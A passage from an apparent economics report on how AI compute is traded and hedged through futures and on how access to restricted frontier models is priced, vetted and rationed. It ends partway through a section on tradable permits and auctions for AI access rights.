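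| $3.60 | $3.90 | $390,000 | +$60,000 | $330,000 |
| $2.50 | $2.50 | $250,000 | −$50,000 | $300,000 |
| $2.50 | $3.00 | $300,000 | −$50,000 | $350,000 |

In the last case, the company would have done better without futures. If its rent always moved 1.5 times as much as the index, it could buy 1.5 times as many contracts and cover the whole rise to $3.90. But it would have to know that ratio in advance, and a company renting H200s in one region may have no contract that tracks its market closely.

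The company also needs cash before June, because exchanges collect losses from traders daily. If the futures price falls to $2.50 in April, the company has to pay $50,000 two months before it saves anything on rent. Futures also do not reserve chips, so if every provider is full in June, the company has $60,000 but cannot rent chips with it. Architect, a derivatives company that plans its own compute futures, has an arrangement with Compute Desk that would let traders exchange a futures position for actual capacity, according to *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5* (Chmiel, 2026).

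Compute futures also lack the link between current and futures prices that storage creates for other commodities. Suppose oil costs $70 today and storing it for a year costs $5. If the one-year futures price is $80, traders can buy oil, store it and sell it forward for a $5 profit, which pushes the futures price back towards $75. GPU-hours cannot be stored, so this trade is impossible. A working paper that Chmiel cites concludes that compute futures prices therefore reflect the rents traders expect, plus a reward for taking risk.

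According to the same paper, long-term rental agreements may set an upper limit on futures prices. Suppose a trader can lease chips for next March at $2.80 an hour while March futures trade at $3.00. The trader leases the chips, sells futures and sublets the chips in March. If the subtenant pays the index price, the trader makes 20 cents an hour whatever that price turns out to be. Many leases do not allow subletting, and the American rule on remote access gives operators more reason to forbid it, so the limit may be loose.

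### Exchanges and regulators

The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended improving the financial market for compute, partly so that startups and academics could use large amounts of computing power. Cash-settled futures would help them only indirectly, for example if neoclouds that can hedge their income borrow more cheaply and build more. The trader Don Wilson expects hedging to reduce the cost of capital, according to Kutler (2026).

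CME and Silicon Data announced their futures in May 2026 and later set a launch date of 5 October. The two contracts would track rents for the H100 and the B200 up to three years ahead. Newcomer reports that Intercontinental Exchange (ICE), which owns the New York Stock Exchange, plans contracts based on Ornn's index. Chmiel describes a different ICE contract, based on an index that adjusts capacity for energy use. Smalera (2026) reports that the prediction market Kalshi launched forward curves for GPU rents on 14 July, and that the contracts also settle on Ornn's index.

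On 19 August, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, asked for public comments on listing compute derivatives. An exchange may list a contract only if it is not easy to manipulate, and a cash-settled contract needs a reliable, public and timely price from a liquid market. In its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026), the CFTC takes the preliminary view that compute may not yet be standardised or liquid enough. The CFTC also asks whether a contract should settle on private data that it might be unable to verify.

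CME's chief executive, Terry Duffy, objected to the length of the review when Kalshi already offered a similar product (Bautzer 2026, *CFTC accused of 'double standards' on compute futures*). On 3 September, Nodal Exchange and Compute Desk announced plans for another contract. On 21 September, the CFTC told CME that its contracts raised "novel or complex" issues and extended the review to 9 November (金融界 2026, *AI算力期货10月上市计划生变*). By the end of October, the CFTC had received more than 100 responses to its request for comment (Srinivasan 2026, *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*).

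The 9 November deadline passed without approval. On 4 November, CME had agreed to a 60-day extension, to early January 2027. According to 金融界, it asked in return that no other regulated exchange list similar contracts in the meantime, so that it would not lose its place to a competitor. The CFTC planned more meetings with the companies that produce the indexes, according to 聯合新聞網's *美期貨交易委員會延後核准算力期貨 交易所受挫*.

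On 3 December, Compute Desk (2026) announced cash-settled futures on a trading venue that Cyprus's securities regulator supervises. The four contracts are based on Compute Desk's indexes of rents for reserved H100, H200, B200 and B300 chips. Only professional traders admitted as members of the venue can trade them. Compute Desk calls these the first compute futures on an EU-regulated venue but gives no trading volume, so it is too early to know whether a company could hedge a large order there.

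Some trading also happens offshore in perpetual contracts, which never expire. If such a contract trades above its index, buyers regularly pay sellers until the gap closes. The Block's *Crypto-style derivatives reach AI compute ahead of planned CME and ICE futures* cites analysts at Bernstein, an investment research firm, who attribute the contracts' early start to lighter regulation. In arguing for approval, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the CFTC that prices might otherwise form on scattered or offshore platforms.

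### Can compute become a commodity?

A commodity market needs buyers who care little about which seller supplies them. Kelly Littlepage, whose company OneChronos wants to run a marketplace that accounts for differences between compute orders, says compute "fails every measure of being a commodity". Littlepage has a rival product to promote, but an earlier attempt to trade computing power supports the claim.

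Deutsche Börse, which runs the Frankfurt stock exchange, set up the Deutsche Börse Cloud Exchange in 2013 with the software company Zimory. The cloud exchange opened for trading in 2015, offering computing capacity and storage in standard units, and closed in 2016. It never attracted enough business. One likely reason is that customers chose a cloud company for its software and support as well as its machines, and found it hard to switch between suppliers.

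Today's plans avoid part of that problem. Deutsche Börse's customers had to run their work on the capacity they bought, while a company that buys cash-settled futures can keep its usual cloud supplier. Many clouds also rent out the same few Nvidia chips, so their products are more alike than general cloud services were in 2015. But plans to trade the capacity itself could still fail as Deutsche Börse's did.

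Computing time cannot be stored, but this does not rule out a futures market, since electricity is also hard to store and has large ones. Enron's attempt to trade internet bandwidth, which is equally perishable, failed. The contrast suggests that standard units and enough willing traders matter more than storage.

Rapid depreciation causes a different problem. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) points out that new chips arrive every 18 to 24 months, so the chip behind a 12-month contract could be obsolete at delivery. This is a strong objection to futures on the chips themselves. A contract on a chip's rent still works as the chip ages, because the contract's price falls, and the H100's rent even rose in 2026 after newer chips had arrived. However, the exchange would have to replace old contracts as customers moved to new chips, and attract traders to each new one.

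The objection that the market is too concentrated is harder to answer. Nvidia supplies more than 80% of the chips, according to *AI Token Futures Market*, and a few hyperscalers own most of the compute. Variant's *Compute as a Commodity*, an investor's assessment, concludes that the market is not yet mature enough to support robust futures trading, partly because of the hyperscalers' share. The largest buyers and sellers also make private deals that may never enter an index. Anthropic's initial payments to SpaceX, at about $5.27 per GPU-hour, were far above the H100 rents in published indexes, although the payments covered a mixture of chips. An index built from neocloud rents could be accurate for startups but leave out most of the industry's spending.

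Brett Harrison, who runs Architect, accepts that no index will match every rental but argues that hedging part of the risk is still worthwhile. His argument holds for a neocloud whose rents usually move with the index, but not for a lab whose contracts follow different prices.

Small markets are also easier to manipulate. Suppose an index averages 100,000 GPU-hours of short rentals at $3.00, weighted by volume. A trader who has bought futures on 730,000 GPU-hours pays $4.00 for 10,000 of the hours in the index, which raises it to $3.10. The trader has overpaid by $10,000 and gains $73,000 on the futures. If the index covered 1 million GPU-hours, the trader would have to overpay by $100,000 to raise it by the same amount, and would lose money.

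Andrawes Bahou, Compute Desk's chief executive, warned the CFTC that indexes based on short rentals would probably face this kind of manipulation. His company sells an alternative index based on larger reserved deals. A few purchases are less likely to influence that index, but the deals are private, so outsiders have to trust the data. David Wender, a former trader quoted by Transformer, says a cloud company could report a high GPU price while secretly discounting storage in the same contract. A trader also loses almost nothing by overpaying its own subsidiary, and Tomasz Piskorski, a finance professor at Columbia Business School, says related companies could trade with one another to create an impression of demand.

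Advocates reply that regulated exchanges clear trades centrally and demand collateral, which makes it less likely that a failing trader leaves others unpaid. These safeguards do not make the index more accurate, and the collateral requirement means that a sudden fall in rents would force traders to find cash quickly, perhaps by selling other assets, while neoclouds were already losing income. Carmen Li, Silicon Data's founder, says futures cannot fix weak demand or bad investment, but they can separate price risk from the other risks of running a business.

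### Buyers outside the index

An index price does not guarantee that anyone will sell at that price. In early 2026, even buyers who faced no legal restriction struggled to find H100s.

Suppose the index is $3.00 and a Chinese company wants 1,000 H100s in a Japanese data centre. Unless the operator has an American licence, the company can lawfully rent at most 750, whether it offers $3.00 or $6.00. If an exchange accepted the company as a trader, it could buy futures and receive cash when the index rose, but the futures would not entitle it to use the chips.

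The hedge might also lose money while the company's rent rises. Export restrictions can lower prices in permitted countries and raise them elsewhere, as seems to have happened in the autumn of 2026. If the index falls from $3.00 to $2.40 per GPU-hour while the Chinese company's rent on the unofficial market rises from $5.00 to $6.00, then on 100,000 GPU-hours the company loses $60,000 on its futures and pays $100,000 more in rent.

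Exchanges may also have to decide which traders to admit. The CFTC asked whether compute needs stricter identity checks than other commodities, and what exchanges should tell customers about a "geopolitically sensitive" product. *Mutual Funds and Commodity Pools for GPU-Backed Assets*, a proposal for regulating investment funds that hold GPUs, recommends basing customer checks on the final use of the chips, partly to prevent sanctions evasion. For a cash-settled future, such checks would control who can bet on the price of compute, but access to the compute itself would still depend on export licences.

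## How access to restricted models is priced and rationed

A company can usually find the price of using an AI model on the developer's website, whereas it has to work out the going rate for renting chips from surveys and indexes. For the most capable models, the developer also decides which customers may buy access.

### Tokens, caps and approval

Businesses that build a model into their own software mostly pay by the token, at one rate for input (the text they send) and a higher one for output (the text the model produces). The rates in Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026), dated 31 August, vary by cloud platform, service tier and region. Users of chat or coding apps are more likely to pay for a subscription with a usage limit, and may be able to buy credits for more use. Anthropic sold its Fable 5 model both ways in June 2026, according to the newsletter article *Behold Mythos!*.

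A usage limit rations capacity without regard to urgency. Suppose a provider can serve 900 requests an hour and ten subscribers each want 120. A limit of 90 each gives a subscriber with a deadline no more than one who is experimenting. If the provider lowers the limit to 80, it can sell the remaining 100 requests as credits, and the subscriber with the deadline can buy some.

Leicht argues in *Cut Off* that these shortages make the best AI models unlike ordinary software, which a vendor can supply to another customer at almost no cost. The argument is strongest when the provider's chips are full.

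Prices and limits control how much a customer uses a model, but they do not stop a paying customer from asking for help with a cyberattack. Developers therefore add safeguards that block risky requests, and run approved-user programmes that relax some safeguards for customers they have checked.

### Who can use Mythos

Mythos is Anthropic's class of models for advanced work in cybersecurity and biology. In April 2026 only about 40 organisations had access to the first version, Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). They got access through a programme called Project Glasswing, whose members used the model to find and fix weaknesses in important software. Anthropic later added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries to the programme.

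| Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Who could buy it at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | $25 / $125 | about 40 organisations |
| Mythos 5, June 2026 | $10 / $50 | selected partners |
| Fable 5, June 2026 | $10 / $50 | the general public, with safeguards |
| Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | $8 / $40 | vetted security teams and life scientists |

A job with 2 million input tokens and 500,000 output tokens cost $112.50 on Mythos Preview and costs $36 on Mythos 5.2, about two-thirds less. Anthropic still vets customers, so vetting rather than price keeps most people out. The Preview price comes from LLM Reference, a database of models. The June prices come from Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026), which notes that they were twice those of Anthropic's next most advanced model. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives the latest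 price and lists a faster service at double the rate.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same underlying model at the same price, but customers had to pass a check to use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards. Most buyers probably lose little by using the public version. On one test of scientific work, Anthropic measured 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2. But Anthropic acknowledged when it launched Fable 5 that the safeguards might block some harmless requests.

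Security teams apply for Mythos 5.2 through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, and biologists through its Life Sciences Verification Program. Approval can cover one field and not another. For Mythos 5, Anthropic removed the cybersecurity safeguards for every Glasswing member but the biology safeguards only for approved biology researchers. Anthropic keeps Mythos customers' data for 30 days by default to monitor for misuse, which is a problem for a bank whose rules forbid leaving data with a supplier. Some security customers may, for now, keep existing agreements that Anthropic stores none of their data. Anthropic plans a system that runs the monitoring on data stored in the customer's own infrastructure.

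Some buyers cannot get access at any price. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei said in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back for four months and had turned away companies under Chinese control. Even Anthropic's approval may not be enough. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that after the June 2026 directive, the security company Dragos and the network company Cisco kept Mythos Preview, while ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, lost it.

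A customer may have to keep paying during such an interruption. Solicitors Journal (2026) explains that AI vendors' standard terms often treat a government order as an event beyond the vendor's control. This excuses the vendor from supplying the service, but usually does not excuse the customer from paying. Large customers can sometimes negotiate a lower fee for such periods, or the right to end the contract without penalty.

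### OpenAI's Daybreak programme

OpenAI's comparable programme admits more kinds of user, including individuals. It began in 2026 as Trusted Access for Cyber. Its early participants included US Bank and the security companies SpecterOps and Zscaler. OpenAI also gave an early cyber model to government testing institutes in the United States and Britain.

In August, OpenAI divided the programme, now called Daybreak, into two tiers. Daybreak Blue relaxes safeguards on some general models for defensive work such as reviewing code and analysing malware. Daybreak Red adds models trained for cybersecurity, which customers may use to test whether an attack on their own systems would succeed. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that the general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of requests for advanced work, such as linking several weaknesses into one attack,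 with its usual safeguards and 2.0% under Daybreak Blue. The specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. These are OpenAI's own measurements, but the gap is large enough to show that customers get very different capabilities from the two tiers.

According to OpenAI's guide to the programme, individuals can apply only for Blue and must be at least 18, have an eligible paid plan, verify their identity and sign in with a physical security key. Organisations describe their security work and how they want to use the models. Red requires separate approval and stronger checks, and its newest model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires a further approval. OpenAI considers the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and how far the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely.

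The guide gives no token price for the cyber models and states that a contract or purchase alone does not guarantee access. Customers must also pass the check, as at Anthropic.

### Anthropic's pause

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models (its most capable ones) until its systems for detecting and preventing misuse are better, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. The pause does not withdraw models already on sale, and because it concerns general release, it seems to leave room for supplying a new model to vetted customers.

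Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei as saying that holding models back had led to "costly delays". The developer bears that cost. Suppose a model would earn its developer 100 a month for a year and cause harm of 150 a month to other people. If the developer delays the release by three months to improve its safeguards, it gives up 300 in profit, but the harm falls to 20 a month, which reduces the total over the year from 1,800 to 180. Customers don't compensate the developer for the delay, and a competitor that releases its model immediately may win some of them.

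### When the highest bidder is the wrong buyer

Developers could admit whoever bids the most. Suppose a developer has only enough staff to vet and monitor one more organisation. A security contractor bids 10 and a hospital network bids 6, and each bid equals what access is worth to the bidder. The contractor controls its staff poorly, so the developer expects its access to cause harm of 7 to outsiders, for example through leaked attack tools. The developer expects the hospital network's access to cause harm of 1.

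| | Bid | Expected harm to outsiders | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Hospital network | 6 | 1 | 5 |

The hospital network is the better recipient by 2, but the developer earns 4 more by choosing the contractor.

If the developer could admit both buyers, it should, because each sale does more good than harm and the total benefit would be 8. This is more often possible with model calls than with chips, since many customers can share one copy of a model. The developer therefore needs to rank buyers only when staff or computing power is short, and can otherwise judge each one separately. It should refuse a ransomware gang that bids 12 and would cause harm of 40, even if the developer has idle chips.

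Bids are a particularly bad guide to value in cybersecurity. A criminal gang bases its bid on the money it expects to take from victims, so it can offer more if it expects to do more damage. Bids also leave out benefits to other people, such as the money banks save when a volunteer repairs free software they use. OpenAI takes some account of these benefits by considering how much an applicant could strengthen cybersecurity.

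### Putting harm into the price

One remedy is a surcharge equal to each buyer's expected harm. The contractor could then offer the developer only 3 and the hospital network 5, so the hospital network would win. This works only if the developer can tell the two buyers apart. If it knows only that the average expected harm is 4 and charges both buyers that amount, the contractor still wins, 6 to 2. A surcharge of 7 on both would drive out the hospital network and leave the contractor.

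A higher token price has a similar weakness, because harm does not depend closely on the number of tokens. An attacker who needs 10 million output tokens would pay $400 at Mythos 5.2's rate and $1,250 at Mythos Preview's. Neither price would deter someone who expects a ransom of $1 million, but the higher one could well deter a university that wants to check a large body of free software.

It also matters who receives the surcharge. If the developer keeps it, the riskiest customers bring in the most money, which gives the developer a reason to approve them. Putting the money into a fund for victims removes that incentive.

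Alternatively, a buyer could post a bond, a deposit that it loses if caught misusing the model. Suppose misuse would earn a buyer 10 and the developer would detect it 20% of the time. A bond of 60 makes the expected loss 12, which is more than the gain. Bonds avoid the need to estimate each buyer's risk in advance, but they require someone to detect and prove misuse. Honest buyers also have to tie up the money. If borrowing costs 8% a year, a bond of 60 costs the hospital network 4.8 a year, most of the 6 that access is worth to it. A criminal using a stolen account would lose nothing, since the bond belongs to someone else.

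With compulsory insurance, an insurer would estimate the harm. If it charges the expected harm plus 20%, the contractor pays 8.4 and the hospital network 1.2. That leaves them 1.6 and 4.8 to offer the developer, so the hospital network wins. An insurer has a strong reason to judge buyers correctly, because it loses money on its mistakes, but it needs records of past claims and a way to trace damage to a particular customer. Both are scarce for AI, and major insurers have tried to exclude AI-related liabilities from corporate policies. Liability insurance also generally excludes deliberate crime, so it works better for careless buyers than for malicious ones.

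Screening before sale needs less precise information, because the developer only has to separate acceptable buyers from dangerous ones. Suppose 20 of 1,000 applicants would misuse a model, each causing net harm of 500, and each honest applicant would create a benefit of 5. Admitting everyone produces a net loss of 5,100. If screening rejects 90% of the misusers and wrongly rejects 10% of the honest applicants, 2 misusers and 882 honest users get access, for a net gain of 3,410. If each check costs 1, the net gain is still 2,410.

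That gain depends on accurate screening. If the check catches only half the misusers, 10 get in, and the loss is 590 before the cost of screening. In that case, the developer should improve its checks before it sells the model. Anthropic gave a similar reason for its pause, although it mainly meant systems that detect misuse by people who already have access.

### Being paid not to sell

Some people who would be harmed by a sale may be able to pay to prevent it. Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti (1996), in *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons*, studied this situation after Ukraine inherited 176 intercontinental missiles from the Soviet Union. The United States and Russia had no use for the missiles but feared they would spread to other countries. Ukraine agreed to give them up and received large payments. In 1994 the United States gave it $350 million in economic aid and another $350 million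 towards dismantling the weapons.

Jehiel and colleagues look for the selling procedure that earns the most when each buyer cares who else gets the item. If every buyer's value and possible losses are known, the most the seller can earn is

R = (L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ) + the larger of 0 and the highest value of (vᵢ − Hᵢ)

Here Lᵢ is the most that buyer i could lose if someone else got the item, vᵢ is what the item is worth to buyer i, and Hᵢ is the total loss to the other buyers if i gets it.

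Suppose two buyers each value the item at 5 and lose 8 if the other gets it. If the seller decides to sell, it can charge the winner 13. The winner pays 5 for the item and 8 to keep it from its rival, which leaves it no worse off than if the rival had bought it. The seller cannot collect anything from the loser, because the loser already suffers its full loss of 8.

The seller can earn just under 16 by keeping the item. It announces that if both buyers take part, each will pay just under 8 and neither will get the item. If only one takes part, that buyer will get the item for just under 5. Each buyer does better by taking part, whatever the other does. If the other takes part, a buyer that stays out loses 8 because the other gets the item, which is worse than paying just under 8. If the other stays out, taking part gets the buyer the item for slightly less than it is worth.

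Keeping the item is also efficient, because a sale would create a gain of 5 and a loss of 8. But each buyer ends up about 8 worse off than if the item had never existed, and the seller's whole income comes from the buyers' fear of a sale.

Jehiel and colleagues also examine a case in which each buyer knows only its own value for the item and the harm it would do to the other buyer by getting it, both equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The seller does best by selling only to a buyer whose value is above 0.75, compared with 0.5 if a sale harmed nobody. Every buyer pays at least 0.375, even with no chance of getting the item. The seller expects to earn about 1.11, compared with 0.42 without the harm.

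This procedure is not always efficient. The harm a buyer would do to others does not affect how much the buyer will pay, so the seller cannot use prices to get an honest answer about it and has to go by the average harm. A buyer who values the item at 0.9 can get it even if they would cause harm of 0.95 with it. For AI, this is a strong argument for checking buyers' identities and records, because an auction would not reveal how much damage they would do with a model.

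### How well the result fits AI models

The calculation of 13 and 16 assumes a single item that only one buyer can have. That assumption fits an exclusive licence to a model better than ordinary access, which a developer can sell to thousands of customers at once.

It also assumes that the seller can commit to its announced rules. After collecting 16, a seller that still has the item could sell it for up to another 13. Buyers who expect this will not pay 16. Ukraine solved the problem by dismantling its weapons. A developer that deletes a model can train another, so its promise not to sell is harder to believe. Anthropic's pause is even easier to reverse, because the company can resume general release when it is satisfied with its safeguards.

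The calculation uses a fixed value for the harm from a sale, but a developer can reduce that harm. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of misuse depends on which safeguards developers use and how they test them. If safeguards cut each buyer's possible loss from 8 to 3, the seller can earn 8 by selling and only 6 by refusing, so a sale becomes profitable and efficient.

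The people at risk also have to be present and able to pay. A competitor of the buyer might meet both conditions, but future victims of fraud do not. A government could pay on their behalf, as the United States did with Ukraine, but this would reward developers for making models that people fear. If each buyer stood to lose 20 instead of 8, the seller could collect 40 for not selling.

Finally, the buyers must not be able to pay each other. Otherwise they could often agree to decline the seller's offer and share the savings. Companies that did this might break competition law, but governments could cooperate more easily.

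### Monitored and unmonitored channels

Customers may look elsewhere if a developer refuses them access or charges them too much. RAND's *Buying Time Against AI Proliferation* (2026) formally models how users choose between governed channels, which society can monitor, and ungoverned ones, which it cannot, according to their relative costs. A policy that changes those costs can move users towards the governed channels, have little effect, or speed up the uncontrolled spread of AI.

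A simple example, not RAND's own, can produce all three outcomes. Suppose 1,000 users all want a capability, and each gets it through whichever channel costs them less. Monitored access costs each user 10. Unmonitored access costs between 5 and 25, spread evenly across users, because only some have their own hardware and technical staff. These costs include effort and legal risk as well as money.

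| Policy | Cost of monitored access | Cost of unmonitored access | Unmonitored users |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 10 | 5 to 25 | 250 |
| Unmonitored access costs 5 more | 10 | 10 to 30 | 0 |
| Both cost 5 more | 15 | 10 to 30 | 250 |
| Monitored access costs 5 more | 15 | 5 to 25 | 500 |

Action against illegal suppliers would have the effect shown in the second row. A rise in the price of all AI chips might raise both costs, as in the third row. A surcharge only on approved access doubles the number of unmonitored users.

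Vetting can also backfire because it makes monitored access more burdensome. A security team that waits weeks for approval or cannot let its data be stored for 30 days may choose a model that nobody monitors. The people who leave are likely to be mostly honest, because those planning misuse have a stronger reason to avoid monitoring from the start. The developer then has fewer legitimate customers to pay for its monitoring, and unmonitored suppliers earn more money for equipment.

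Even a policy aimed only at unmonitored access may work for a limited time. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) studies people and groups that acquire a capability when it is worth more to them than it costs. The cost of reproducing a capability usually falls as chips and methods improve. If it starts at 100 and halves every year, someone who values the capability at 30 will acquire it after about 1.7 years. A control that doubles the cost delays this by one year, but a hostile state that values the capability at 500 will buy it immediately with or without the control.

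Sytsma concludes that governments should use the extra time to build defences and to control the other things someone needs to cause harm with an AI capability. For a biological weapon, these might include laboratory materials.

### Open models as substitutes

A model with published weights is the clearest alternative to a restricted one, because people can use it without the developer's approval. Solicitors Journal notes that open models often outperform larger closed ones on less hardware, though usually several months later. It compares the spread of open models to the 1990s, when the United States restricted exports of strong encryption but free software spread it around the world anyway. The most capable AI models are harder to spread this way because they run on their owners' servers and usually need a data centre. Both obstacles weaken as open models improve and become cheaper to run.

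Substitutes also limit what a developer can charge. If an open model can do a $36 Mythos job for $5, a customer will choose Mythos only if the better result is worth at least $31 more. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, is uncertain how much of the market such "good enough" AI will take.

The case for withholding a model changes when substitutes appear elsewhere. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) models the decision using the benefits of access, how many defenders a release would reach, how hard the model would be for them to use, and when substitutes appear.

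Suppose a developer withholds a model for a year and an equally good open model appears after four months. Misuse would do 10 units of harm a month, and defenders would gain 6 units of benefit a month from access. Withholding prevents 40 units of harm, because misusers can switch to the open model after four months. If defenders also switch then, they lose 24 units of benefit, and withholding has a net benefit of 16 units. If their employers do not let them use the open model, they lose 72 units over the year, and withholding does net harm of 32 units.

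An approved-user programme avoids much of this loss, because defenders get the restricted model from the start while most attackers have to wait. This is the strongest argument for programmes such as Glasswing and Daybreak. The advantage depends on accurate vetting and on reaching enough defenders, and many small organisations never apply.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that closing access to open-weight models without other forms of governance moves the problem to places that are harder to see. It cites the spread of compressed copies of models, which run on cheaper hardware, and users switching to services in other countries. This is reasonable evidence that some users move, but whether a restriction is worth having depends on how many give up and whether those people were dangerous. The argument also applies less directly to Mythos, which Anthropic has never published, than to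 a model that people can already download.

### Resale

Approved customers can profit by reselling their access to people who have been refused it. If an approved customer pays $40 per million output tokens and an unapproved buyer would pay $400, the customer could earn $360 on each million. The buyer may want to avoid monitoring or may live in a country where the model isn't offered. In either case, the developer no longer knows who is using the model and may blame the approved customer for what the buyer does.

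OpenAI forbids Daybreak customers to resell or share access, or to build it into products for their own customers. It approves particular organisations and workspaces, and the physical security keys make an individual's account harder to hand over. Requests to GPT-6 Cyber must come from internet addresses that OpenAI has approved.

The threat of losing access discourages resale much as a bond would. For a security firm whose access is worth $1 million a year, a 10% chance of losing a year's access costs $100,000 on average, so reselling access for $50,000 isn't worth the risk. A company set up only to obtain an account has nothing comparable to lose, so developers need to check that applicants have a real business.

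A complete ban would also prevent useful resale. A small hospital may have no staff who could use a cyber model, but it could benefit from a security company that does. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes a separate partner programme that lets approved companies use OpenAI's cyber models in their products and services for customers. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) names Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks among these companies. The hospital gets protection through a company that OpenAI has already checked.

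Authorised sellers can also handle payment. According to AWS's *Claude Mythos 5*, Amazon's cloud customers pay for the model through its marketplace, and the charge appears on their ordinary cloud bill. They still need Anthropic's approval.

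## Tradable permits and auctions for access rights

BIS ties each export licence to a named user, and OpenAI bars its approved customers from reselling access, so holders cannot transfer either permission to someone who would make better use of it. Under a tradable permit scheme, by contrast, a public authority caps total use, issues rights that add up to the cap and lets their owners trade them. An ordinary market for GPU-hours has no cap, so use grows whenever someone installs more chips.

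Governments have used tradable rights for air pollution, radio spectrum and airport landing times. For AI they exist only as proposals.

### A cap and a trade

Suppose that after x units of compute, one more unit is worth 120 − x to company A and 80 − x to company B, net of its cost. With no limit, A uses 120 units and B uses 80.

A regulator caps the total at 100 units and gives companies A and B 50 permits each. One more permit is worth 70 to A and 30 to B, so both gain if B sells to A at a price in between. They keep trading until A has 70 permits and B has 30. One more permit is then worth 50 to each company, which is the market price.

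A has paid 1,000 for 20 permits worth 1,200 to it, and B has received 1,000 for permits worth 800 to it. Each gains 200, for a total of 400. The regulator did not need to know anything about either company's business.

Trading lowers the cost of the cap, but the two companies still lose 2,500 compared with unlimited use. The scheme is worthwhile only if the 100 units of use it prevents would have caused more than 2,500 in harm.

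The regulator could also auction the permits. At a price of 50, A wants 70 permits and B wants 30, so the auction leads directly to the same result. The regulator collects 5,000, which the companies would have kept if the permits had been free.

### When the starting split matters

If B starts with all 100 permits, it sells 70 to A, and the companies still end with 70 and 30. The starting split affects how much money each company ends up with, but not how much compute it uses. This is Coase's argument about bargaining, applied to permits. The economist David Montgomery proved in 1972 that a competitive market in pollution licences meets the target at the lowest total cost, however the licences are first distributed.

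The result depends on trade being nearly free. Suppose each permit costs 10 to transfer, in legal work and checks on the buyer. If the permits are split equally at first, trade stops when A has 65. If A starts with all 100, trade stops when A has 75. Bluffing about private valuations has a similar effect.

It also depends on buyers having money. The medical research group's project is worth 120, mostly to future patients, but the group has a budget of 30 and cannot buy a permit at 50. If the regulator gives the group a permit, the group can keep it and do the research. A regulator that wants universities or hospitals to have access therefore has a good reason to give them permits rather than rely on the market.

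The Los Angeles market in smog permits assigned factories at random to different permit cycles. This let the economists Meredith Fowlie and Jeffrey Perloff test whether the permits a factory received were linked to how much it later emitted, and they could not reject the prediction of no link. But those factories were mostly not competing to put one another out of business, as AI developers may be.

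Montgomery's proof also assumes that no company is big enough to move the price. Robert Hahn analyzed the case where one is in 1984. Suppose A is a dominant company and B is now a crowd of small ones with the same total demand as before. If A starts with all 100 permits, it sells only 20, because each extra sale lowers the price it gets for the others. If A starts with 40, it buys too few, because each extra purchase raises the price it pays for the others.

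| Permits A starts with | What A does | Price | Permits A ends with | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | sells 20 | 60 | 80 | 100 |
| 70 | does not trade | 50 | 70 | 0 |
| 40 | buys 20 | 40 | 60 | 100 |

A permit market with a dominant company works perfectly only if the regulator gives that company exactly as many permits as it would have ended up with anyway, and a regulator that knew this number would have little need for a market. This is a serious problem for any AI permit because five companies own most of the world's AI compute. A dominant company might also buy permits just to keep them from competitors, which would be easier than buying up chips because the cap stops anyone from creating more permits.

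### A cap or a charge

A regulator could charge 50 per unit instead of limiting the quantity, and let companies use as much as they like at that price. If it knows demand exactly, total use is 100 under either method. In 1974, Martin Weitzman worked out which method is better when the regulator is unsure of demand.

Suppose each unit turns out to be worth 20 more or 20 less than the regulator expected, with equal probability. Total use would be 140 or 60 under the charge, but would stay at 100 under the cap. The better choice depends on how harm grows with total use.

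| Harm from each extra unit | Best total, low or high demand | Average loss with a charge of 50 | Average loss with a cap of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| always 50 | 60 or 140 | 0 | 400 |
| zero up to 50 units, then rising by 1 per unit | 87 or 113 | 533 | 133 |

Weitzman's formula gives the difference directly:

advantage of the charge = σ² × (v − h) ÷ (2 × v²)

Here σ² is the variance of the regulator's error (20², or 400), v is how fast the value of another unit falls as total use rises (0.5 in the example), and h is how fast the harm from another unit rises (0 or 1). The charge does better than the cap when v is larger than h, and worse when v is smaller.

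Carbon dioxide from data centres fits the first row, because each extra tonne does about as much damage as the last. Training very capable models may fit the second, if harm rises sharply once a model can help people build weapons. That would favour a cap, although a cap set above the dangerous level would not help. Regulators can also combine the methods by selling extra permits at a high fixed price, which limits the cost if they have set the cap too low.

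### Three proposals for AI

Three proposals published in 2026 would each cap something different. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi) proposes a limit on the power that companies use to run models. *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph) proposes a limit on the compute used for risky training. "Plan A", the policy programme in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, would limit how many chips and robots companies may build.

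| | Bornstein and Bedi | Christoph | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is capped | power used for inference, through a limit per operation | compute for high-stakes training runs | production of compute and robots |
| Who issues the rights | a governing body, free of charge | a regulator, possibly by auction | governments, to the highest bidder |
| Who may trade | companies above a size threshold | developers | companies |
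| How it is checked | heavy penalties, with little detail on inspection | random audits and rising penalties | monitored industrial zones and registered chips |

### Allowances for running models

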